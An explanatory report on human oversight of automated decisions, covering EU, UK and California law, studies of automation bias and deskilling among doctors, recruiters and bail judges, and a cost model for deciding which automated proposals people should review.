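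The benefit of a second checker depends on how independent the two checkers are. Suppose each catches 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a false match in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases, so together they catch 84%. If the same lookalikes fool both, together they still catch only 60%. The word "separately" suggests independence, but two colleagues looking at the same pair of photographs will probably make some of the same mistakes.

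Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system, report serious incidents to the developer and the authorities, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system may create certain risks even when used as instructed. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system of a kind listed in the Act makes or helps make a decision about them.

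Article 26 doesn't mention the reviewer's time. Its phrase "necessary support" could reasonably include time, since a reviewer with 12 seconds per case can hardly check anything. But deployers remain free to organise their own resources, so an inspector who wanted to challenge a workload would have to rely on that general phrase.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are:

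| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in recruitment, education or access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, a developer that has lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

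### California's narrower definition

California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Their effective date is 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. The duties to notify people and let them opt out start on 1 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie, which also reports that the agency's board expects to revise the rules over time.

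A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

An earlier version, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, meaning that its output is used as a key factor. That would have been close to the CJEU's approach in SCHUFA. The agency dropped this test after broad criticism, and the final definition focuses on how the reviewer works rather than on how much the output influences the result. A Californian loan officer who studies every score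 and every file could therefore follow the score almost every time and still count as the person who decided.

People can't always opt out of automated decision-making, even when the technology replaces a person. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* describes exceptions to the opt-out right for businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer and for certain uses in hiring.

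### A recruiter who reads 50 of 1,000 applications

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for one job. Software ranks them by predicted suitability. A recruiter carefully reads the top 50, interviews some of the applicants and hires one. The other 950 applicants receive a rejection email, though nobody has opened their applications.

| Rule | The 950 unread applications | The 50 that the recruiter reads |
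|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated; unlawful unless an exception applies | Human, unless the ranking largely settles the result |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Solely automated; lawful with safeguards and limits on sensitive data | Human, if the review meets the ICO's criteria |
| California | Probably automated; notice and sometimes an opt-out from January 2027 | Human, if the recruiter analyses the ranking and the application |
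| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk system that needs human oversight | High-risk system that needs human oversight |

When the recruiter chose to stop at 50, she didn't know whom she was excluding. The software determined that by evaluating each applicant. This makes it hard for her to argue that she made a decision about all 1,000 people. She could argue that if she had excluded everyone without a driving licence for a driving job, because the ICO accepts that software sometimes only applies a rule that a person has set, as when a shop decides in advance which payment cards to take.

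According to the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, an employer can treat a recruitment tool as mere support only if a human makes every decision about whether a candidate progresses. Its *Recruitment rewired* adds that employers must apply human involvement consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage. The recruiter's careful work on the top 50 therefore doesn't count as human involvement in the other 950 decisions.

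At five minutes per application, a recruiter would need about four hours to read 50 applications and 83 hours to read 1,000. Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) predicts that many employers will instead accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. If 10% of the rejected candidates asked for a person to look again, the recruiter would have 95 more applications to read, which would take about eight hours. The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that only 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, the recruiter would have two more applications to read.

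An employer in the EU is in a harder position because it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. It could argue that automatic rejections are necessary for entering into a contract because it cannot fill the job without them. A candidate could reply that the employer could have hired a second recruiter or written a narrower advertisement. Relying on consent is also difficult, since people who need a job may not feel free to refuse. If another company supplies the ranking, then under SCHUFA that company may itself have taken a solely automated decision.

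In California, the employer could claim that the recruiter analysed the ranking as a whole. But the rule also requires analysis of other relevant information, and the most relevant information about the candidate in 700th place is in the application nobody opened. The candidate seems to have the better argument, although the definition, unlike the ICO's guidance, does not explicitly require a review for each person.

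Under the AI Act, the employer might argue that the software is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for the recruiter. The Act exempts preparatory tasks, and CMS's guide gives the example of pre-sorting applications before a human evaluator takes over. But the guide warns that an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates may be high-risk, and that description fits this software much better. The exemption also does not cover systems that profile people.

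The recruiter could still satisfy much of Article 14 without reading another application, because she understands the ranking, knows about automation bias and is free to open application 51. The employer could therefore comply with Article 14 but breach Article 22 of the GDPR, since Article 14 is mostly about whether a person can intervene and Article 22 depends on whether anyone did.

### Do these rules expect too much of people?

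In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that these policies assume abilities people lack. Reviewers tend to defer to automated advice and are poor at judging when it is wrong, so they may override good recommendations and accept bad ones. Giving reviewers authority, training or an explanation of the output does not reliably solve this.

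Green also objects that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Officials who would hesitate to let an unreliable algorithm decide who gets a benefit may be comfortable with it once a caseworker has the final say. If the caseworker can't correct the algorithm, the system is still faulty, but the public has a false sense of security and the agency and its supplier can blame the caseworker. Poland's job centres, where clerks could overrule the computer but rarely did, fit this description fairly well.

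Before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all, provide evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy expects of them, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. None of the rules in this section goes that far. The ICO asks whether reviewers have authority and training, and Article 14 covers whether they can understand and override the system, but a deployer can satisfy both without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

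His proposal would be harder to apply outside government. A public agency can hold a consultation before it buys a system, but a small employer using standard recruitment software has no obvious public to consult and may have too few cases to test its own reviewers. Evidence from other employers would help only if their reviewers worked in similar conditions.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share much of Green's scepticism. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023) they describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice something that software does badly, add a person who does it well, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. It can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, such as software that works too fast for anyone to follow and a person who stops paying attention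 because the software is usually right.

They argue that the law should specify what the person is there to do and regulate the whole arrangement so that the person can do it. A reviewer might be there to correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons, treat the affected person with dignity, take responsibility, or slow things down. These jobs need different conditions, and someone who does one well may be useless for another.

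What the recruiter needs to do depends on the purpose of her review. If her job is to correct the software's errors, the top 50 is a poor place to look, because she can find only candidates it ranked too high. The good candidates it ranked too low are among the 950. If the aim is to give rejected candidates a hearing, she needs to be available to those who ask, and it matters less which applications she read beforehand. If somebody has to answer for the ranking, that person needs the power to change or stop it, but may not need to read any applications.

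Some existing rules already specify part of the person's role. Article 14(5) gives the two people who check a biometric match a specific task, and Article 14(2) makes reducing risk the general aim of oversight. Articles 22 and 22A are much vaguer about why a person should be involved. Specifying the role gives a regulator something to test, though it does not answer Green's doubt about whether people can perform it. In the UK, a minister could use Article 22D to declare that a hiring process has no meaningful human involvement if the reviewer sees only the candidates the software has already favoured.

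## How often do reviewers catch a wrong proposal, and are their overrides any good?

Ben Green objected to human oversight policies mainly because they give reviewers a task people can't do well. Researchers can test this by planting bad advice and counting how many people follow it. Overrides in real work are harder to judge, because refusing a proposal often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. If a judge rejects a proposal to release a defendant, for example, no one can see how the defendant would have behaved after release.

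### Skill and readiness to object

Reviewers can catch more wrong proposals just by objecting more often, but they will then reject more right ones too. Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. It separates this readiness to object from the ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones.

Suppose a reviewer at the benefits agency feels some level of suspicion about each file. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but a few right suspensions look odd and a few wrong ones look normal, so the reviewer will make some mistakes. The reviewer overrides a proposal whenever suspicion passes a certain level, and lowering that level makes the reviewer readier to object. The reviewer's skill, called *sensitivity* in the theory and written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong proposals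 arouse and the average for right ones.

If suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for right and wrong proposals, then d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate). Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 2% becomes −2.05. The agency's reviewers caught 60% of wrong proposals and overrode 2% of right ones, so their d′ is 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.3.

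The table compares these reviewers with two alternatives. As before, 50 of the 1,000 weekly proposals are wrong, and a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a wrongful payment.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrongful suspensions missed | Right suspensions refused | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers as they are (d′ = 2.3) | 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 99 |
| Same skill, readier to object (d′ = 2.3) | 80% | 7% | 10 | 68 | 108 |
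| More skill (d′ = 2.9) | 80% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 59 |

If the agency told its reviewers to be more sceptical, they might catch ten more wrongful suspensions but refuse 49 more justified ones, leaving the agency slightly worse off. Adding the claimant's latest payslip to each file could catch the same ten without the extra refusals, because it would help reviewers see which proposals are wrong. Fear of blame only makes reviewers less willing to object.

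### Why people miss errors

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Researchers first described it in aviation, as Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

Automation bias is hard to separate from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who opens a file marked "suspend payment" may start by looking for reasons to suspend. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave doctors the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. At least part of automation bias therefore seems to be a general tendency to defer to advice, and a colleague's mistaken opinion could mislead a reviewer just as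 badly.

Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. Suppose the developer improves the agency's system until only 5 of the 1,000 weekly proposals are wrong. Reviewers with the same catch rate and false override rate as before would catch 3 of the 5 and refuse about 20 correct suspensions. The weighted harm would be 5 × 4 = 20 without review and 2 × 4 + 20 = 28 with it, so review would now make the agency's decisions worse. If reviewers notice that most of their objections are mistaken, they will reasonably object less, and will then miss more of the remaining errors.

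People may also stop trying when a system is good. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites a study by Dell'Acqua of recruiters working with AI of different quality. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

Fatigue adds to the problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A reviewer who reads suspension files all day, or a programmer who answers a software agent's approval prompts all afternoon, has to keep looking for errors for much longer than that.

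Many reviewers never learn which of their decisions were mistakes, so they have little chance to improve. They may not even discover that the whole system performs poorly. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw one alert at a time, so they could not measure either figure.

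### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for every image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

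| Radiologists | Correct readings after right advice | Correct readings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists read only 45.5% of images correctly when the advice was wrong. They may have caught the wrong advice somewhat more often than that, because a radiologist can reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one.

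The radiologists never read these images without advice, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. They also knew that no patient would be affected. The 30% error rate was far higher than in clinical use, which could have made attentive radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work. The study is good evidence that radiologists at every level are vulnerable to wrong suggestions, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would catch them in a real clinic.

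An eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews does include a baseline. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 breast screenings with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, and 39% when they worked with AI. The AI had given no prompt for these cancers, and the readers seem to have taken that as reassurance. The study had few readers and deliberately included many AI errors, so 39% is a rough figure too.

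Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI findings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. For the scans with these false findings, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. With so few readers in each group, one expert who was unusually unwilling to accept AI findings could have made a large difference.

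Language models give doctors a written diagnosis rather than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model whenever they chose. One group received advice with serious errors planted in half the cases, while the other received the model's unaltered advice. According to Sánchez, the doctors who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. Training therefore did not prevent the problem. It may have reduced it, but there is no way to tell from this trial because every doctor had taken the course.

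Reviewers would sometimes reach the same wrong answer as an AI without seeing its advice, because some cases are hard for both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and produced possible diagnoses each time, but showed them to the doctor in only some of the consultations.

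When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations where the advice was visible and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. Without the hidden-advice group, researchers might have attributed the full 55.8% to automation bias, although the difference between the groups was only 17 percentage points. That difference was not statistically significant, so the true effect of showing the advice could range from a slight reduction in these matches to a large increase.

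Overall, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with the advice, compared with 62.3% without it. This difference probably overstates the benefit in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the doctors without AI look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

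### Biased advice about applicants

The 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that they showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, although the result could be mistaken for automation bias.

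The researchers first asked members of the public to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. Each professional then chose between 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending, and earned more if the chosen person had done more sums or repaid more money. One group chose alone. A second group received recommendations from a fair system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received recommendations from a system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told each group how its system treated gender and nationality.

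Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Because they followed it so little, professionals who had AI earned no more than those who worked alone.

Yet the discriminatory system still affected the outcome. Professionals who worked alone slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair system favoured neither sex, though their bias over nationality remained, and those who used the discriminatory system favoured men. People can therefore ignore most of a system's advice and still pass on some of its prejudice if the advice always favours the same group.

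The experiment is a limited test of whether people catch errors, because the discriminatory recommendations were legally and morally wrong but often right about who would perform well. In the researchers' own checks, the discriminatory models were correct about 91–92% of the time and the fair ones 84.5%, so a professional who wanted the highest payment had a reason to accept the discrimination. The stakes were also only a few euros. The 13 participants who joined follow-up interviews and workshops asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

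Kyra Wilson and colleagues found much stronger deference in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people. Participants chose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from simulated AI systems that favoured particular racial groups. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, they selected candidates from all groups at similar rates. With a biased system, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. The researchers controlled the résumés for quality, so participants often had little besides the AI's advice to help them choose. That may explain much of the difference from the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where professionals could compare applicants' education, income and interview scores.

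### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge argued in 1983, writing mainly about industrial plants, that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to step in when something goes wrong. The operator then gets less of the practice people need to keep a skill, while the situations that need a person become harder. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors could rely on skills learned by doing the work by hand, but their successors would never have had the chance to learn them.

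Reviewers often need to be able to do the task without the system to catch its mistakes. A doctor who can no longer spot a growth unaided can't notice that the AI has missed one. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this loss of skill, because doctors routinely record how often they find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to detect growths in the colon. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

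The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI was still associated with fewer detections after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but many other explanations remain possible. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully once they were used to having help.

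There is also evidence on the other side. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". Sánchez found only one study that directly measured loss of skill, the Polish one, and treats its result as an early warning.

AI helps doctors detect adenomas while it is switched on. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the system available may accept some loss of unaided skill in return, but that loss matters more if the hospital relies on its doctors to notice when the system fails.

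### How good are judges' overrides?

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors, so they knew which advice was wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) evaluates real overrides, which is harder. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

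A lenient judge may see more misconduct because she releases riskier people, even if she judges risk very well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This separates skill from leniency, much as d′ separates skill from readiness to object.

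The judge had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The researchers filled this gap in four steps.

1. They used the fact that the court assigned cases almost at random among judges working at a given time. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, so differences in outcomes came from the judges' decisions.
2. They took everyone below a particular risk score and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released.
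3. They drew a straight line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Its value there estimates how much misconduct there would have been if judges had released the whole group.
4. They repeated this for other risk scores, which gave them the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate.

The estimate was 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm would have released and 14.7% for all defendants. The method's reliability depends on how far the line has to extend beyond the observed judges, which is not far in the low-risk groups because many judges released nearly everyone in them. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and worst possible outcomes for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

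By the main estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Judges released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, so about 20 more people in every 1,000 missed court or were arrested again. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

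Releasing everyone would even have led to a lower misconduct rate, an estimated 14.7% compared with 15.9% among the defendants the judges did release. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the defendants the judges jailed would have been less likely to commit misconduct than those they released.

Angelova and colleagues checked whether judges caring more about violent crime than missed court dates could explain their results. The results were similar when they counted only violent arrests and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The patterns were also similar across defendants' race, age and level of education. But the judges may have had some other goal, and arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend on where the police look.

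Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other studies. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients responded to treatment.

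### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did for defendants with similar scores, and they gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. They had no more years on the bench than the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, and no other background characteristic clearly predicted performance.

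The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information the algorithm lacked. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. Besides the score and the facts behind it, the report contained details such as the defendant's address and telephone number, a description of the charge, and any warning from the officer who prepared it. Weaker judges were more likely than better ones to jail defendants who lived in another state or had no telephone number, although neither was a good sign of risk. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged by the officer as a particular concern, although both facts predicted misconduct.

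Weaker judges also set money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points at the same risk score. Setting bail requires guessing what the defendant can afford, and the report gave no information about the defendant's finances. The better judges more often used conditions such as supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

The researchers also studied how judges' release decisions changed after they handled a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release in another case. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the arrest provided almost no information about the next one. Even so, weaker judges reduced their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges did not react measurably.

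In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the better judges on mental health, drug use and financial resources. These explanations are less certain than the main result. Estimates for individual judges are noisy, and the researchers classed a judge as better if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the better group probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm. But the differences between judges weren't just luck, because those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

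A court might therefore improve its decisions by letting only its better judges override the algorithm, but it would first have to identify those judges. Neither a judge's number of overrides nor their seniority would help it do so.

### When people improve on the system

Results from other courts are less discouraging. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who use risk scores, including the first randomised field trial, which tested a widely used tool called the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they did not make significantly more or fewer errors about reoffending than judges who did not see them.

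A related analysis found that the tool's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges' own decisions, because it recommended cash bail too readily. Judges in that court were right to be wary of the tool, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to defer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign that judges rely too much on algorithms, and note that recommendations in Virginia lost influence over time. Kentucky's recommendations had a larger effect, at least near the cut-off, so how much influence recommendations have may depend on whether the law gives judges a reason to comply.

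The clearest case of staff noticing a tool's mistakes comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and found that workers were more likely to go against the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong.

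These workers could check the score against the caller's account and the county's records, whereas the mammography readers had only the image that the AI appeared to have read. A score calculated from the wrong data may also be easier to notice than one that uses the right data badly. The study gives reason to expect useful overrides from people who have their own source of information, but it is weaker evidence about errors that don't show up in the file.

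People and AI can also do better together than either does alone. Kaya and Bogers examined 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its software suggests candidates, and recruiters can look at the suggestions or go straight to their own search. Recruiters working alone produced lists with a fairer balance of women and men than the software did. Recruiters who looked at the suggestions and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

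Jobindex had hidden names, photos and gender from its recruiters, which removed one way for prejudice to affect their choices. The recruiters also chose when to use the suggestions, and may have done so for jobs where a gender-balanced list was easier to find. The study measured gender balance rather than who would have been best at the job.

Breast screening provides stronger evidence that AI can improve human work. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each image without AI. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. In signal detection terms, the AI improved the radiologists' skill, because they found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The trial didn't test AI alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists added.

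An older trial did compare doctors with the AI alone, and the AI scored higher. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, then a leading language model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and the family doctors in the 2026 simulation did benefit from AI advice, but that study did not report how they compared with the assistant alone.

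*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. People who are better at a task are probably also better at judging when to ignore the AI's advice. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so reviewers who once had that advantage may have lost it, unless they have information about the case that the system lacks.

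## Which proposals should a person review?

Reviewers make an organisation's decisions more accurate only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. They have a good chance of doing that with some proposals and hardly any with others, so the organisation has to choose which ones they spend their time on.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a share *e* of proposals is wrong, and reviewers have a catch rate *h* and a false override rate *f*. Two kinds of mistake remain after review. Reviewers miss some wrong proposals, which make up *e*(1 − *h*) of all cases, and they refuse some right ones, which make up (1 − *e*)*f*. The final error rate is therefore

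*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review it would be *e*, so review reduces errors only if

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The left side is the share of cases that reviewers put right, and the right side is the share they spoil.

At the benefits agency, 50 of the 1,000 weekly proposals are wrong. Suppose its reviewers catch 40% of those, or 20, and miss 30. If they also refuse 1% of the 950 right proposals, they add 9.5 mistakes, and the total falls from 50 to 39.5. If they refuse 3%, they add 28.5, and the total rises to 58.5. Because there are 19 right proposals for every wrong one, review reduces mistakes only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the false override rate. These reviewers must therefore refuse fewer than about 2.1% of right proposals. If the developer cut the system's error rate to 1%, they would have to refuse fewer than about 0.4%.

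In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hospital where an AI tool diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly, and asks how often the doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. In the simplest case, there are two possible diagnoses and the doctors' mistakes are independent of the tool's. If the doctors replace the tool's answer whenever they disagree, they catch 80% of its errors but overturn 20% of its correct answers, and the hospital's accuracy falls to the doctors' own 80%. Because the tool is right nine times as often as it is wrong, overriding it improves accuracy only if the doctors' catch rate is more than nine times their false override rate, and here it is only four times.

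The same doctors could still help by objecting only when they are very sure. If that meant catching 30% of the errors and overturning 2% of the correct answers, accuracy would rise to 91.2%. A reviewer who is worse than the system at the whole task can therefore still improve its results, but only by judging well when to object.

### Adding the harm

Suppose a wrongful suspension costs £2,000, counting missed rent, debt and the work of putting it right, and a wrongly continued payment costs £200. The reviewers who refuse 3% of right proposals raise the number of mistakes from 50 to 58.5. However, they prevent 20 wrongful suspensions, which would have cost £40,000, and add 28.5 wrongly continued payments, which cost £5,700. They therefore prevent a net £34,300 of harm a week, so review is worth up to £34.30 per case. If the staff time costs more than that, the agency should look for a cheaper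 way to protect claimants.

When a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a missed one, the cut-off for proposing a suspension should be about 91%. If the agency still uses 70%, its reviewers spend part of their week rejecting proposals that the agency could easily have prevented by raising the cut-off.

### What the formula leaves out

People want more from a reviewer than a low error rate. In-Mind cites research suggesting that people expect a human to be better at considering their circumstances and easier to persuade. A claimant benefits from being able to explain a missing document to someone, even if the decision stays the same. An agency may also want a named official to answer for each suspension. Either reason could justify a review that adds a few mistakes, provided the reviewer can do the job.

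The formula also treats errors as independent. Suppose all 50 wrong suspensions in a week come from one employer that reported its payroll twice. A reviewer who spots the shared cause can have all 50 stopped, but one who doesn't will probably miss them all. A catch rate of 40% could therefore mean that reviewers catch 20 errors every week, or all 50 in two weeks out of five and none in the other three. The average harm is the same, but in the second case the agency would gain more from looking for shared causes than from asking reviewers to take more care with each file.

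Errors can also be concentrated in one group. The value of *e* is the same whether 50 wrongful suspensions are spread across the population or all affect disabled claimants, but the second case is a different problem and may be unlawful discrimination.

### Choosing by doubt, stakes and reversibility

So far the agency has reviewed everything or nothing. Suppose its system is less certain about 200 of the 1,000 proposals, and that 30 of the 50 wrong ones are among them. The table assumes the same reviewers as before, who catch 40% of wrong proposals and refuse 3% of right ones.

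| | 200 less certain proposals | 800 more certain proposals | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong proposals caught | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right proposals refused | 5.1 | 23.4 | 28.5 |
| Change in number of mistakes | −6.9 | +15.4 | +8.5 |
| Net harm prevented | £22,980 | £11,320 | £34,300 |
| Net harm prevented per review | £114.90 | £14.15 | £34.30 |

Reviewing only the 200 less certain proposals reduces the number of mistakes from 50 to 43.1, while reviewing all 1,000 increases it to 58.5. Each review of a less certain proposal also prevents eight times as much harm as a review of a more certain one. But if the agency wants to reduce harm rather than the number of mistakes, it should still review the other 800 if each review costs less than £14.15.

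The agency has to consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. For example, one proposal might have a 15% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost the claimant £500. Another might have only a 4% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would cost the claimant £10,000 because they would lose their home. The expected harm is £75 for the first and £400 for the second, so a person should review the second one first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

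Mistakes do more harm when they are hard to reverse. An agency can repay a missed payment, but it can't undo an eviction. Sometimes the agency can make an action easier to reverse instead of reviewing it more carefully. If it gives claimants 14 days' notice before a suspension, some people who would have been wrongly suspended will send the missing document in time, and each remaining error will do less damage. Notice does little for people who are too ill to open their post, so their cases still belong near the front of the review queue.

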